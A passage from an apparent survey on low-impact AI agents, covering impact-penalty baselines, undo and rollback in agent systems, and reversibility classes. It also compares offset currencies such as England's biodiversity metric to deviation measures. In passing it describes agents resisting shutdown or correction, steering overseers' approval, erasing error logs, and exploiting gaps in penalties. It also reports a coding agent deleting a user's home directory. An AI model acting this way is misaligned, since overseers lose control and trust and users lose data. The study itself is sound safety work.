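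A larger penalty solves the problem here. If both hourly charges are between about 0.18 and 1 point, the agent does best under the hourly reward by making the careful repair and leaving the site up. With the single reward, no positive charge has that result. So this objection is mainly a warning about setting the scaling factor, but it is a serious one, because a designer who has never thought about the logs cannot tell that 0.1 was too low.

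The next objection is that many tasks are never finished. An agent that runs a chemical plant or answers customers all day earns its reward little by little, and the designer has no completed state to reward.

Finally, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid shutdown. If the owner switches off the website agent in its fifth hour, the agent loses the points for the remaining hours. An agent that receives a single reward loses no reward if it is shut down after collecting it.

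The designer can partly answer the point about shutdown by still counting the hours the site is up after the agent is switched off, so that a shutdown does not by itself lower the total. But an agent that expected the site to fail without it would still do better by staying on. It would also have reason to stop the owner from taking the site down for maintenance, unless the penalty for interfering exceeded the reward at stake.

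### Restarting the baseline or ruling out undoing

Krakovna also suggested a remedy for designers who cannot rewrite the reward. The designer keeps the inaction baseline but restarts it whenever the agent earns a task reward, so that later effects are compared with what would happen if the agent did nothing more. After the agent cures cancer, the baseline is a world in which the patients live, so killing them would add to the penalty even if the designer never specified that they should survive.

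The restart also removes the agent's reason to undo damage. If the website agent has wiped the logs by the time it earns its reward, the missing logs become part of the new default, and the agent gains nothing by recovering them from a backup. Krakovna would therefore add a rollout at each restart, so that the agent is penalized at that moment for harm still to come. This gives it a reason to clean up before collecting its reward, but not afterwards.

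The method also depends on rewards being rare. Designers often give an agent small rewards along the way to guide its learning, and each of these would restart the baseline. If the agent got a reward at every step, its baseline would in effect be the stepwise baseline.

Alexander Turner once included "no offsetting" in a list of properties that an impact measure should have, meaning that an agent should never gain by making the world more like it was or would have been. The stepwise baseline removes that gain, but it also removes the agent's incentive to close a front door it has opened.

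Turner saw that an agent could evade the rule by arranging the reversal in advance. It might build a machine that, at the press of a button, takes the vase off the belt and then puts it back. The agent would press the button and collect its reward without taking a separate action to undo anything. Turner was unsure whether to forbid such arrangements. If the agent were penalized separately for every movement of a machine it built, it might be unable to build a self-driving car to take somebody to work. Turner has since dropped this way of grading impact measures.

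### Sorting effects by their causes

Lindner and colleagues would use a causal diagram to identify the task's effects. If the task has a goal state, these are the states that the diagram shows as direct results of reaching that goal state. The agent must leave those effects in place and may undo any others.

This partly solves the case of the pink cars. The nanomachines spread because of the agent's choice of paint, and a car can be pink without them, so in a detailed diagram their spread would count as a by-product. In a cruder diagram with a single box for "cars painted", the rule would protect the spread from being undone. But some harm does result from the goal. If the goal is to shut down a power plant and a hospital loses electricity as a result, the rule would stop the agent from starting a backup generator. Lindner and colleagues also leave open how to apply the idea to tasks without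 a goal state.

The remedies give different results in the three main examples:

| Remedy | Cured patients | Spreading nanomachines | Front door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline, with a reward for every state in which the task is done | Safe only if the reward mentions their survival | Agent gains by stopping them | Agent closes it |
| Inaction baseline restarted at each reward, with rollouts | Safe | Agent pays once, then has no reason to stop them | Agent closes it |
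| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Safe | Agent pays once, then has no reason to stop them | Agent leaves it open |
| Causal diagram | Safe | Depends on the detail of the diagram | Agent closes it |

A later proposal does without the sorting. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, assume that the designer has a true objective but will reveal it only later. If the chance of learning it is *p* at every step, the agent's best course until then is to maximize

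$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R(s)]$ is the reward for state *s*, averaged over all the objectives the designer might have. $\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)]$ is the average of the highest total reward the agent could get from that state once it knew the objective.

Suppose the owner is equally likely to want flowers in the vase or the vase cleared away, and the agent earns 10 points for meeting either request. The second average is 10 if the vase is intact, because the agent can meet either request, and 5 if it is broken, because the agent can only clear away the pieces. If *p* is 0.1, keeping the vase whole is worth an extra half point at every step. This gives the agent the same reason to close the door as to leave the rescued vase on the floor.

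The designer still has to decide which objectives are possible and how likely each one is, which again requires value judgments. Keeping options open can also lead to interference, as with the agents that took sushi off a belt in case a future task required it. Turner and colleagues add that an agent with an interest in its own future abilities may try to prevent people from correcting it.

### Recent changes and old ones

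All these remedies classify an effect by its relation to the task, but timing matters too. Naiff and Goel observe in *Low-impact agency* (2023) that people often want an agent to undo its temporary changes soon afterwards. Reversing a change from long ago may do severe harm, because other people have made decisions based on it.

Users often don't say that they want a change to be temporary. Someone who asks an agent to mute the phone during a doctor's appointment expects it to ring that evening, but someone who just asks for the phone to be muted may want it to stay silent. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements of various kinds. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The study also examined 156 runs in which a model had met only some of the requirements, and one recurring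 mistake was changing a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. The study kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and newer models may do better.

A mistaken change can be worth keeping once people have come to rely on it. If an agent wrongly moves a weekly meeting from Tuesday to Thursday and moves it back before anyone notices, nobody loses anything. Moving it back three months later would disrupt people who have arranged childcare and train journeys around Thursday. The inaction baseline still has the meeting on Tuesday, so a penalty based on the calendar alone would reward the agent for moving it back even then. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, likewise count a restoration as exact only if no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

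Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans for a limited period and compares the result with that of doing nothing from the start of the period. If the period covers the trip to the store, the agent has a reason to close the door. Last year's changes are already part of the default, so it has no reason to reverse them. But within the period the agent may still put the vase back on the belt, and the comparison doesn't include damage that occurs after the period ends.

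### Who would object?

A designer who has neither a complete list of permitted changes nor a causal diagram can use a simpler test, which is to ask who would object if a large effect were reversed now. Nobody would object if the agent closed the front door or stopped the nanomachines, so it should do both. The cured patients would object to dying, and the owner of the vase would object to having it put back on the belt. The word "now" matters because people can come to rely on a change. Most of the team might object to cancelling the Thursday meeting after three months, even if nobody would have objected in its first minute.

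If even one person is likely to object, the agent should stop and ask. Naiff and Goel suggest a similarly cautious rule for measuring impact, under which an act counts as impactful if it is impactful to any one person. They expect people to agree more readily on how much an act changes than on whether the change is good. But the objection should not decide the outcome. Someone who has received a payment by mistake may object to returning it, and a person with the authority to decide has to weigh that objection. In the essay on low impact, the agent's fallback is also to ask its operators. It reports its large effects to them in order of size, and they decide which ones to allow.

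The test still requires value judgments, because the agent has to predict what people will mind. People also can't object to a reversal they don't know about. The essay warns that the agent could steer its programmers towards approving the consequences it prefers. Whoever decides should therefore see an independent log of what the agent changed rather than rely on the agent's own account.

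## Testing whether an undo restores the earlier state

If an agent is supposed to undo an effect, someone has to check that the undo worked. This is easiest in software, where a program can copy a file before changing it and later compare the two versions byte by byte. Nobody can compare two states of a wetland that exactly. If undo commands fail even in software, a designer has little reason to give an agent credit for undoing an effect without checking the result.

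### Rollback and compensating transactions

Database engineers have worked on this problem for decades. They group related changes into a transaction. While it runs, the database usually locks the records involved, so other users have to wait. If something fails, the database uses its log to restore the old values, which is called a rollback. The old values are still right because the locks kept anyone else from building on the changes. If nothing fails, the database commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent and releases the locks.

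Locks become a nuisance when a transaction lasts for hours or days. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into smaller ones, $T_1$ to $T_n$, that commit one at a time. Each has a compensating transaction, $C_i$, that cancels its effect. If the job breaks down after step *j*, the system cancels the completed steps, latest first:

$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_2, C_1$$

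Garcia-Molina and Salem don't require a compensating transaction to return the database to its earlier state, because other transactions may have changed it since. Their example is an airline booking. If a flight has 50 reservations, the saga adds one, and two other customers then book, the count is 53. Resetting it to 50 would drop the two later bookings from the count, so the compensating transaction has to subtract one instead, which leaves 52.

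Engineers use "compensating" broadly here. Cancelling the seat reservation is an undo, because the same seat is free again, while sending a voucher to a customer who lost a seat would be compensation in the usual sense. Sagas also let other users see half-finished results. If the saga briefly held the last seat, another customer may have found the flight full and booked with a different airline. Cancelling the reservation does not bring that customer back.

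The cancelling step can itself fail. A rollback needs only the log, but a compensating transaction is a program, so the system has to keep its code safe too. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software engineers, recommends steps that are safe to repeat in case the compensation breaks down halfway. For example, "cancel reservation 17" is safe to repeat, but "subtract one from the count" would cancel two seats if it ran twice.

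### Undo in systems for language-model agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. If one agent books a hotel and another then fails to get the flight, the system cancels the hotel. It records each step, along with the action that would reverse it and the later steps that depend on it, because a model may lose track of early steps in a long conversation. Separate agents check the work because Chang and Geng doubt that a model can reliably find its own mistakes.

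*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs failures in cloud services and can undo its own repairs. The system measures how badly a service is doing by its alerts, broken service agreements and lost capacity. An agent then tries a repair of at most 20 commands. If the service is worse afterwards, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. The system refuses any command it cannot reverse or replaces it with a milder one, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

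The ability to undo made the agents much better at their task. On 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o, now an old model, the system solved nine when it could undo a failed attempt and try again, three when it could retry without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. Without undoing, each retry had to start from the worse state that failed repairs had left the service in. The sample is small, but the result supports giving some credit for undoing. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, which penalizes a reversal as a second change, an agent would have less reason to undo a failed repair before trying another.

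The system also comes with a proof that no repair attempt leaves the service worse than at the start. The proof assumes what the designers call faithful undo, meaning that undoing an action restores the earlier state exactly. It also assumes that no other agent changes the service at the same time. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is still difficult when an application keeps its own data or interacts with outside systems.

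The proof also compares only the beginning and the end of an attempt. In one example, the agent stops the service, installs a faulty version and restarts it. The severity score rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. The system counts this attempt as harmless, although customers would have had no service in the meantime.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four kinds:

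- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that has created a file can delete it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further step can make the result acceptable. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data, allow neither.

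They use these categories to analyze what happens when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. If the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, some loss is unavoidable, however well it plans from then on. In their experiments, an agent that went back only as far as the first conflict wasted about a fifteenth as many steps as one that started again, with no detectable drop in quality. But the tools were simulated, and each was labelled with its category in advance. Outside a simulation, an action's category can change after the agent has acted. For example, creating a file is reversible until a colleague writes something in it.

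An agent can also look for a way to undo an action before taking it. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), people list in advance which tools reverse which others, and a program searches that list for a way to reverse each proposed action. It scores the reversal by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. The researchers tested six models on airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and service area, with the largest gains for weaker models on airline tasks, and fell in most of the others. Kang and colleagues warn that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the program prevented, and that finding a reversal in the list doesn't prove it will work.

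### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi did test whether the way back works. They first defined five classes of action, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | A record of the earlier state, the power to write it back, and no outside observer | Act, then tell the user |
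| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act without authorization |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements. First, the earlier state must have been fully recorded before the change. Second, whoever performs the undo must already have permission to restore that state without another person's help. Third, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of who had access to a folder may meet the first requirement, but the agent may still lack permission to reset the access, and a stranger may already have read a document in the folder.

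Waghmare and Sufi used an AI system to help draft labels for 536 tools that agents can use. They labelled 333 tools as R0, 31 as R1 and 115 as R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, including all 31 labelled R1, and kept the R1 label for only one of them. Of the other 30, Sufi moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

This review is weak evidence about any particular tool, because Sufi is one of the authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. Some of the disagreement also comes from the unsettled question of whether a notification sent with a change counts as telling an outsider. Still, one of the R1 label's authors rejected the label in 30 of 31 cases, which should worry a designer who planned to give automatic credit for every tool that has it.

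### Restored files and lost work

In the main experiment, an agent edits a file, a colleague may edit it afterwards, and then someone undoes the agent's edit. The researchers compared three ways of undoing it. The first puts back a saved copy of the whole file. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a merge, compares the saved copy with the later versions and tries to remove only the agent's change. The researchers ran each combination on four small files that differed in characters and line endings.

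| Colleague's later edit | Put back the whole file | Put it back only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier file restored, 4 of 4 | Earlier file restored, 4 of 4 | Earlier file restored, 4 of 4 |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work erased, 4 of 4 | Undo withheld, 4 of 4 | Only the agent's edit removed, 4 of 4 |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased, 4 of 4 | Undo withheld, 4 of 4 | Undo withheld, 4 of 4 |

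Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases with a later edit. Each restored file matched the agent's starting file byte for byte, so anyone who checked the undo by comparing the file with the saved copy would have passed it.

The baseline determines whether an impact penalty counts this loss. Under the starting-state baseline, the restored file has a deviation of zero and the agent gets full credit. The missing paragraph counts as a deviation under the inaction baseline, because the colleague would have written it even if the agent had done nothing.

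That protection fails when the colleague was responding to the agent. Suppose the agent wrongly changes a price from 40 to 45 euros. A colleague notices the edit, looks up the price and corrects it to 50. Without the agent's mistake, nobody would have looked, so the inaction baseline still has the outdated 40. Restoring the old file then brings the penalty to zero but deletes the correct price. The reversed meeting that people had planned their weeks around is a similar case.

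The same loss occurred in SQLite, a widely used database program. The agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. In both tests, deleting the table undid the agent's action but also destroyed the row, and the database again looked exactly as it had at the start. A more careful procedure first checked for later additions and left the table alone.

An ordinary rollback could not reverse changes to existing rows, because the tool had committed each change before the agent could issue the command. The researchers instead wrote an undo that restored the saved old value only if the agent's value was still there. It restored the row in both tests where nobody else had changed the database, and in both where someone had changed a different row. When someone had changed the same row, the undo left the newer value in place.

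An undo can also reverse the wrong change, as happened in Git, which programmers use to store successive versions of a project. The usual way to undo a saved version is to step back by one, and this worked in ordinary cases. But if a colleague had saved another version after the agent, stepping back removed the colleague's version from the project's history and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so in this case the work was recoverable. When the agent's version had completed a merge of two lines of work, stepping back restored the files but not the markers Git uses to record that a merge is under way.

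The last experiment concerned an agent that closes a browser tab while someone has a draft open in it. The researchers reopened the tab and looked for the text:

| Kind of draft | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Complete | Complete | Empty |
| Plain text box, page saves every edit | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Plain text box, page saved only the first edit | Complete | Complete | First edit only |
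| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The Safari results came from a different test method, so they may not be due to the browser alone. But even within one browser, closing a tab was harmless on some pages and destroyed the draft on others, so a single label for "close tab" cannot be right for every page.

All these tests used tiny artificial examples, usually two or four versions of the same text, which the researchers chose to probe particular claims. The counts therefore don't estimate how often undo commands destroy work in offices. Later edits were always finished before the undo began, so nobody knows how the methods perform when two people write at once. The tests still establish that a perfect match with the earlier state is not enough, since one counterexample is sufficient to show this.

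Recorded runs of an agent on standard tests give some idea of how often the conditions for an exact undo hold. Waghmare and Sufi found 59 occasions in these runs when the agent had added text to a file, and only 15 met their conditions for relying on a private backup. In a simulation, the backup restored the file exactly in all 15.

### Undo in research and in products

Researchers have paid little attention to rollback in agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relating to agents that carry memories, permissions or unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 include any means of rollback. Some of the 27 only correct the agent's own memory, while others reverse a half-finished series of steps. Undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment, is rarer still. The survey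 covers research, so the count doesn't show how many products have an undo command.

Most products do have one. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined 38 coding tools and other agent systems that people can install and use, along with 12 research systems. Of the 38, 34 document some form of rollback or undo. Hapuarachchi then looked for public reports of people using recovery features on real work:

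| Recovery feature | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Log of the agent's actions | 25 | 7 |
| All eight kinds of feature | 128 | 19 |

Besides the 19 full recoveries, 54 reports describe a partial recovery, 45 describe a failure, and in ten the outcome is unclear. These counts can't be used as failure rates because most reports come from a website where programmers post problems, and few people go there to say that an undo worked. Comparing features is more informative, because much the same bias applies to each. Logs did best and never failed outright, since they let people see what had happened and repair it themselves.

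One of the failures resembles the experiment with the saved file. A user of Aider, a coding assistant, ran its undo command to remove a bad edit and also lost some of their own uncommitted work, which Git had no saved version of. In another case, the revert command in Kilo Code reversed the main agent's edits but not those of the subagents it had started. A designer who credited the main agent for that revert would have missed the remaining damage, much as some impact penalties don't count a subagent's actions.

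The worst case involved Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. A user asked it to set up a project and chose "allow always" when an installation got stuck. The agent then ran a folder-deletion command on the user's home directory. The approval feature had worked as designed, and an undo could have helped only if someone had made a backup first.

Hapuarachchi found no product that could compensate for what an agent had done in an outside system, even though sagas have inspired much of the research. Two of the products clean up their own records when a later step fails, but neither can, for example, cancel an order the agent placed with a supplier. A designer who wants to credit agents for such repairs would have to build the means of repair as well as the penalty.

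### What counts as a verified undo

Something other than the agent should confirm that the agent's undo worked. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) separates acting from checking in a system that operates ordinary applications for a user. The user lists what should change and what must stay as it is. When the agent reports that it has finished, a separate program checks the current screen against both lists. For example, if the agent was asked to postpone a briefing by a day, the program checks that the calendar entry has moved and that the flight booking is unchanged.

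The user's confidence cannot replace this check. In a study with 37 participants, Yang and colleagues replayed identical agent behavior through their new interface and through an ordinary chat. People felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more with the new interface.

An undo can also remove the record of the error, so the record has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach. With that added to the conditions that Waghmare and Sufi recommend, an undo is verified if a person or program independent of the agent has confirmed all of the following:

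1. A complete record of the earlier state existed before the agent made the change. It covers everything that matters for later use, including things that users rarely see, such as Git's merge markers.
2. Whoever performed the undo had the authority to write that state back.
3. The method has worked in a test under the same conditions, such as the same kind of page in the same browser.
4. A fresh inspection of the thing itself shows that the mistaken change is gone, including any part of it made by subagents.
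5. Everything that other people have legitimately added or corrected since the change is still there.
6. Nobody outside saw, received or acted on the changed state before the undo.
7. The log still shows both the error and the undo, and the agent has no means of editing it.

If only the sixth condition fails, the agent or its owner still has to compensate the people affected.

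## Deciding what counts as an equal replacement

When an agent can't undo its damage, it can offer something in exchange, such as a new vase for a broken one. To judge whether the new vase is worth as much as the old one, the owner needs a measure that applies to both, such as price, volume or how well they hold flowers. Lawyers who study environmental markets call such a measure a currency. Every currency leaves out most of the differences between two things, so an exchange can count as equal even when the owner loses something the currency doesn't measure.

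### What a currency leaves out

Salzman and Ruhl (2001), in *Apples for Oranges*, use marbles to illustrate the problem. Children who swap identical blue marbles only need to count them. If some marbles are yellow, the children must also track color. But if some are radioactive, a child can make a series of swaps that are fair by number and color and still take home a dangerous collection.

Salzman and Ruhl look for differences of type, place and time in real markets, and a program in Los Angeles had all three. Oil refineries there could buy and scrap old cars instead of cutting their own emissions of volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog. The program compared the emissions by weight, and it took more than 17,000 cars off the road.

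The cars had spread their fumes over about 12,000 square miles. Environmental justice groups complained that most of the trades came from four refineries close to two Latino communities, so the remaining pollution was concentrated in about 20 square miles. The type of pollution changed too. Volatile organic compounds include more than 600 substances, and critics said that those from refineries were more likely to cause cancer than those from cars. Timing also mattered, because the same fumes produce smog at some hours and seasons and almost none at others. A trade could therefore involve equal tons of pollution and still leave the refineries' neighbors worse off.

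Measures of damage to software can have similar gaps. Suppose a coding agent deletes ten tests from a program and writes ten new ones, and its designer measures the damage by the number of tests. The count is unchanged, but the new tests may be of a different type, checking the color of buttons instead of payments. They may also protect somebody else's code instead of the billing team's, or run once a month instead of after every edit.

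One response is to keep the simple unit and accept what it leaves out. Everyone understands an acre, including neighbors and local politicians, and Salzman and Ruhl count that as an advantage. Another response is to convert everything into money or risk to human health. This works badly for habitat, which has no market price and often little connection with anyone's health. The estimates also take months and are given as ranges, whereas a trade needs a single figure.

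The remaining option is a more detailed currency. Jewelers price diamonds by quality as well as weight because buyers think the extra inspection is worth paying for. A detailed currency for wetlands could include how much floodwater they hold, how well they filter it and how many people live downstream. But each added measurement costs money, and if the total gets too high, people stop trading. Salzman and Ruhl found that simple currencies had replaced complex ones in American wetland trading, and that most trades were measured in acres.

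Software designers have less reason to settle for a crude measure of equivalence, because a program can compare thousands of features of two files in a second. But they still have to choose which features to compare, and training pushes an agent to exploit any they forget.

### England's biodiversity units

If we count only area, a hectare of old meadow equals a hectare of mown lawn. Multiplying area by habitat condition partly corrects this, and the Australian state of Victoria has used such a unit, the habitat hectare. However, this measure lets better condition make up for lost area. If condition runs from 1 for poor to 3 for good, one hectare in good condition is worth three in poor condition. A developer could then build on two of three poor hectares, bring the third up to good condition and report no loss, even though a bird that needs a large territory would have lost two-thirds of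 it.

England uses a more detailed currency. Defra's *Statutory biodiversity metric (including small sites)* (2023), published by the government's environment department, gives the number of biodiversity units in an existing habitat as

$$U_{\text{lost}} = A \times D \times C \times S$$

and the number in a newly created one as

$$U_{\text{created}} = A \times D \times C \times S \times R_D \times R_T$$

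Here $A$ is the area in hectares. $D$ is distinctiveness, which scores the type of habitat from 0 for land of no value to 8 for threatened and internationally scarce habitats. $C$ is condition, usually from 1 to 3, and $S$ raises the value by up to 15% where the habitat is a local priority. $R_D$ and $R_T$ are multipliers that reduce the value of new habitat because it may fail and takes time to grow. If the new habitat is off the development site, another factor can cut its value by a quarter or a half, depending on how far away it is.

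Suppose a developer clears one hectare of hazel scrub in moderate condition, in a place with no special priority. Hazel scrub has a distinctiveness of 4, and moderate condition scores 2. The developer plants 1.2 hectares of gorse scrub on another part of the site. Gorse has the same distinctiveness, is easy to establish and takes five years to reach moderate condition, which gives it a time multiplier of 0.837. The sums are

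$$U_{\text{lost}} = 1 \times 4 \times 2 \times 1 = 8$$

$$U_{\text{created}} = 1.2 \times 4 \times 2 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.837 \approx 8.04$$

The units balance and the rules allow the exchange, but the hazel is gone. Any animal that lived on the nuts has lost its food, and the formula has no term for animals. The law also requires a gain of 10%, so the developer owes about 0.8 units more. These can come from any kind of habitat that Defra measures by area, and need not include hazel.

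Matching the loss with new hazel would take 2.13 hectares, compared with 1.2 hectares of gorse. Hazel scrub is harder to establish (a multiplier of 0.67) and takes ten years to reach moderate condition (a multiplier of 0.700), so one hectare earns only about 3.75 units. The multipliers are meant to guard against failure, but here they also let the developer use less land by switching to a different habitat.

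*The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (Defra, 2024; last updated June 2026) acknowledges these limits, describing the units as a proxy for biodiversity and no substitute for expert advice. It also notes that the metric sets no minimum size for the replacement. If a developer fells one wood and makes up the units by improving another, the country ends up with less woodland.

According to research cited by the OECD, a 10% increase in England's biodiversity units would bring only small gains for plant species and negligible gains for birds, butterflies and other invertebrates. A more detailed measure would help, but the OECD adds that no single measure can cover everything that matters about biodiversity. Measures that combine area and condition tend to represent species poorly, so species need to be measured separately as well.

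### Like-for-like rules

A regulator with a crude currency can limit the damage by restricting what people may exchange. Like-for-like rules require the replacement to be of the same kind as the loss. Salzman and Ruhl observe that the cruder the currency, the tighter these restrictions tend to be. England combines its detailed currency with rules that become stricter as the lost habitat becomes more valuable:

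| Distinctiveness of the lost habitat | Example | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Cereal field | Any habitat of the same or higher distinctiveness |
| Medium | Hazel scrub | Another medium habitat in the same broad group, or any habitat of higher distinctiveness |
| High | Lowland heath | The same habitat |
| Very high | Lowland meadow | The same habitat if possible, otherwise another of very high or high distinctiveness |
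| Irreplaceable | Ancient woodland | No number of units; the developer must agree separate compensation |

Developers also can't make up for a lost hedge with a stretch of river, or for damage to a canal by improving a ditch. Defra treats irreplaceable habitats most strictly, removing them from the calculation because nobody can recreate them in a reasonable time.

Like-for-like rules raise the price of replacement habitat because few landowners can supply the same kind that was lost. The rules can also prevent a better use of the money. When a project harms migrating birds, protecting their breeding grounds in another region may help them more than protecting a similar patch of land next door. For similar reasons, South Africa's guidance has moved away from strict like-for-like towards offsets that serve wider conservation priorities, which conservationists call "like-for-better" exchanges.

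Some regulators set an exchange rate instead of forbidding an exchange. In Long Island Sound, near New York, nitrogen from water treatment plants depletes the water's oxygen, with the worst effects at the western end. Analysts proposed dividing the Sound into zones and weighting each plant's nitrogen by the harm it does there. This is a sensible way to handle differences in location, but Salzman and Ruhl warn that people will exploit any rate that departs from real costs. If a rule counted an acre of marsh as equal to five acres of pond, but marsh cost only twice as much per acre to create, developers would replace every lost pond with marsh, and the ponds would gradually disappear.

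A strict rule makes damage harder to offset, which is partly an advantage. The OECD notes that developers have less reason to avoid damage when they can look further afield for cheap offsets. An impact penalty should likewise preserve an agent's reason to avoid damage.

The drawbacks apply less to agents. A low-impact agent doesn't have to find a seller in a market with few sellers. If it breaks a vase that has no equal, it gets no credit for replacing it, and nobody has to halt a housing project as a result. Strictness does have one drawback for the vase's owner, because an agent that gets no credit for an imperfect replacement has no incentive to provide one. The designer may have to instruct the agent to do so.

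### Two vases

The designer of an impact penalty also picks a currency, in the form of the deviation measure. The two best-known measures are built from what the agent can still do in the actual state and in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y* if it behaves according to the policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is at most 1, and at exactly 1 the formula gives the chance of ever getting there under the best policy.

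Relative reachability compares the actual state $s_t$ with the baseline $s'_t$ by averaging the losses of reachability over all *n* possible states, $y_1$ to $y_n$:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left\{0,\; R(s'_t;y_i)-R(s_t;y_i)\right\}$$

Attainable utility uses a list of *m* goals, each with its own reward. $V_j(x)$ is the most reward that the agent could collect for goal *j* if it started from state *x*:

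$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|V_j(s_t)-V_j(s'_t)\right|$$

The first formula is a truncated difference because taking the maximum with zero discards gains. The second is an absolute difference, which counts gains as much as losses. A designer can use either kind of difference with either measure, as in the gridworld experiments.

An agent breaks vase A and replaces it with vase B. B was the last vase in a shop that has since closed, so an agent that had done nothing could no longer buy it. Nobody can mend a broken vase, but the agent can break a whole one at any time. A full description of the room has four possible states: only A is whole, only B is whole, both are whole, or neither is.

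In the baseline, A is standing on the table. From there the agent can reach two states, A alone and neither. With B on the table it can reach B alone and neither. It has lost one state and gained one. With $\gamma_r$ at 1, the deviation is:

| How the designer measures deviation | Agent breaks A and supplies nothing | Agent breaks A and supplies B |
|---|---|---|
| Four states, losses only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
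| Four states, all changes | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Four states, losses minus gains | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two states, "a whole vase" and "no whole vase" | 0.50 | 0 |

With truncated differences, the agent is still penalized for the loss of A, and supplying B doesn't change the penalty. With absolute differences, supplying B is a second deviation that doubles the penalty, so an agent trained on that version would do better to leave the table bare.

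Supplying B helps in the last two rows. In one, the designer subtracts gains from losses, so the new state cancels the lost one. In the other, the description of the room doesn't distinguish between the vases, so swapping them makes no difference, whether the formula counts losses, all changes or losses minus gains. The figures in the last row are out of two states rather than four, so only the comparison within each row matters.

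This result depends on the shop being closed. If vases like B were always for sale, the agent could reach the states with B whether or not it had bought one yet, so supplying the vase would not change the penalty in the first three rows.

Attainable utility depends on the list of goals in the same way. Suppose the two goals are to display vase A and to display vase B, each worth 1 point. In the baseline, the best attainable scores are 1 for A and 0 for B. After the swap, they are 0 for A and 1 for B. The average absolute change is 1, compared with 0.5 if the agent had broken A without replacing it. But if the only goal is to keep flowers in water, the score is 1 with either vase, so the change is 0.

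Adding up gains and losses with their signs is a dangerous way to reward compensation, even though it seems obvious because it resembles ordinary bookkeeping. Suppose a room contains one vase, and an agent has a single chance to bring in a coin. The room has six possible states, since the vase is whole or broken and the coin is absent, heads up or tails up. Without the agent, the vase is whole and the coin is absent, and two states are reachable from there.

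If the agent breaks the vase and brings in the coin, it loses one state, a whole vase with no coin. It gains two, a broken vase with the coin showing heads and a broken vase with the coin showing tails. The deviation is (1 − 2)/6, or about −0.17. A negative penalty is a reward, so bringing the coin more than offsets the penalty for breaking the vase. The agent would score higher still by bringing the coin and sparing the vase, unless going through the vase saves enough time to make up the difference.

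The problem is that every state has the same weight, as every acre does in a simple land market. A designer could weight states by how much people care about them, and the general formula in Krakovna and colleagues allows this, but choosing the weights would again require value judgments.

Empowerment, a related measure from research on how agents explore, has the same weakness in a purer form. It measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. In a world without chance events, it equals the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about within a set number of steps. The agent can bring about two states with A on the table and two with B, so its empowerment is 1 bit either way. If it breaks A and doesn't replace it, only one state is left and its empowerment falls to zero. A penalty on lost empowerment would therefore give the agent full credit for replacing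 A with B.

A measure based on empowerment would also treat many worse exchanges as equal replacements. In the Krakovna and colleagues task with sushi on a conveyor belt, an agent could replace the dish with a vase. Its empowerment could stay the same because it would have as many options as before, even though the hungry person at the end of the belt would get a vase instead of sushi. Relative reachability would detect the loss because it compares states one by one, and the states with sushi are no longer reachable.

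### How coarse the description should be

In all these examples, the features in the designer's description settle whether two things are equal before any formula is applied. Armstrong and Levinstein make this step explicit. They describe each possible world *w* by a list of variables, $V_w$, and treat two worlds as equivalent if their lists match:

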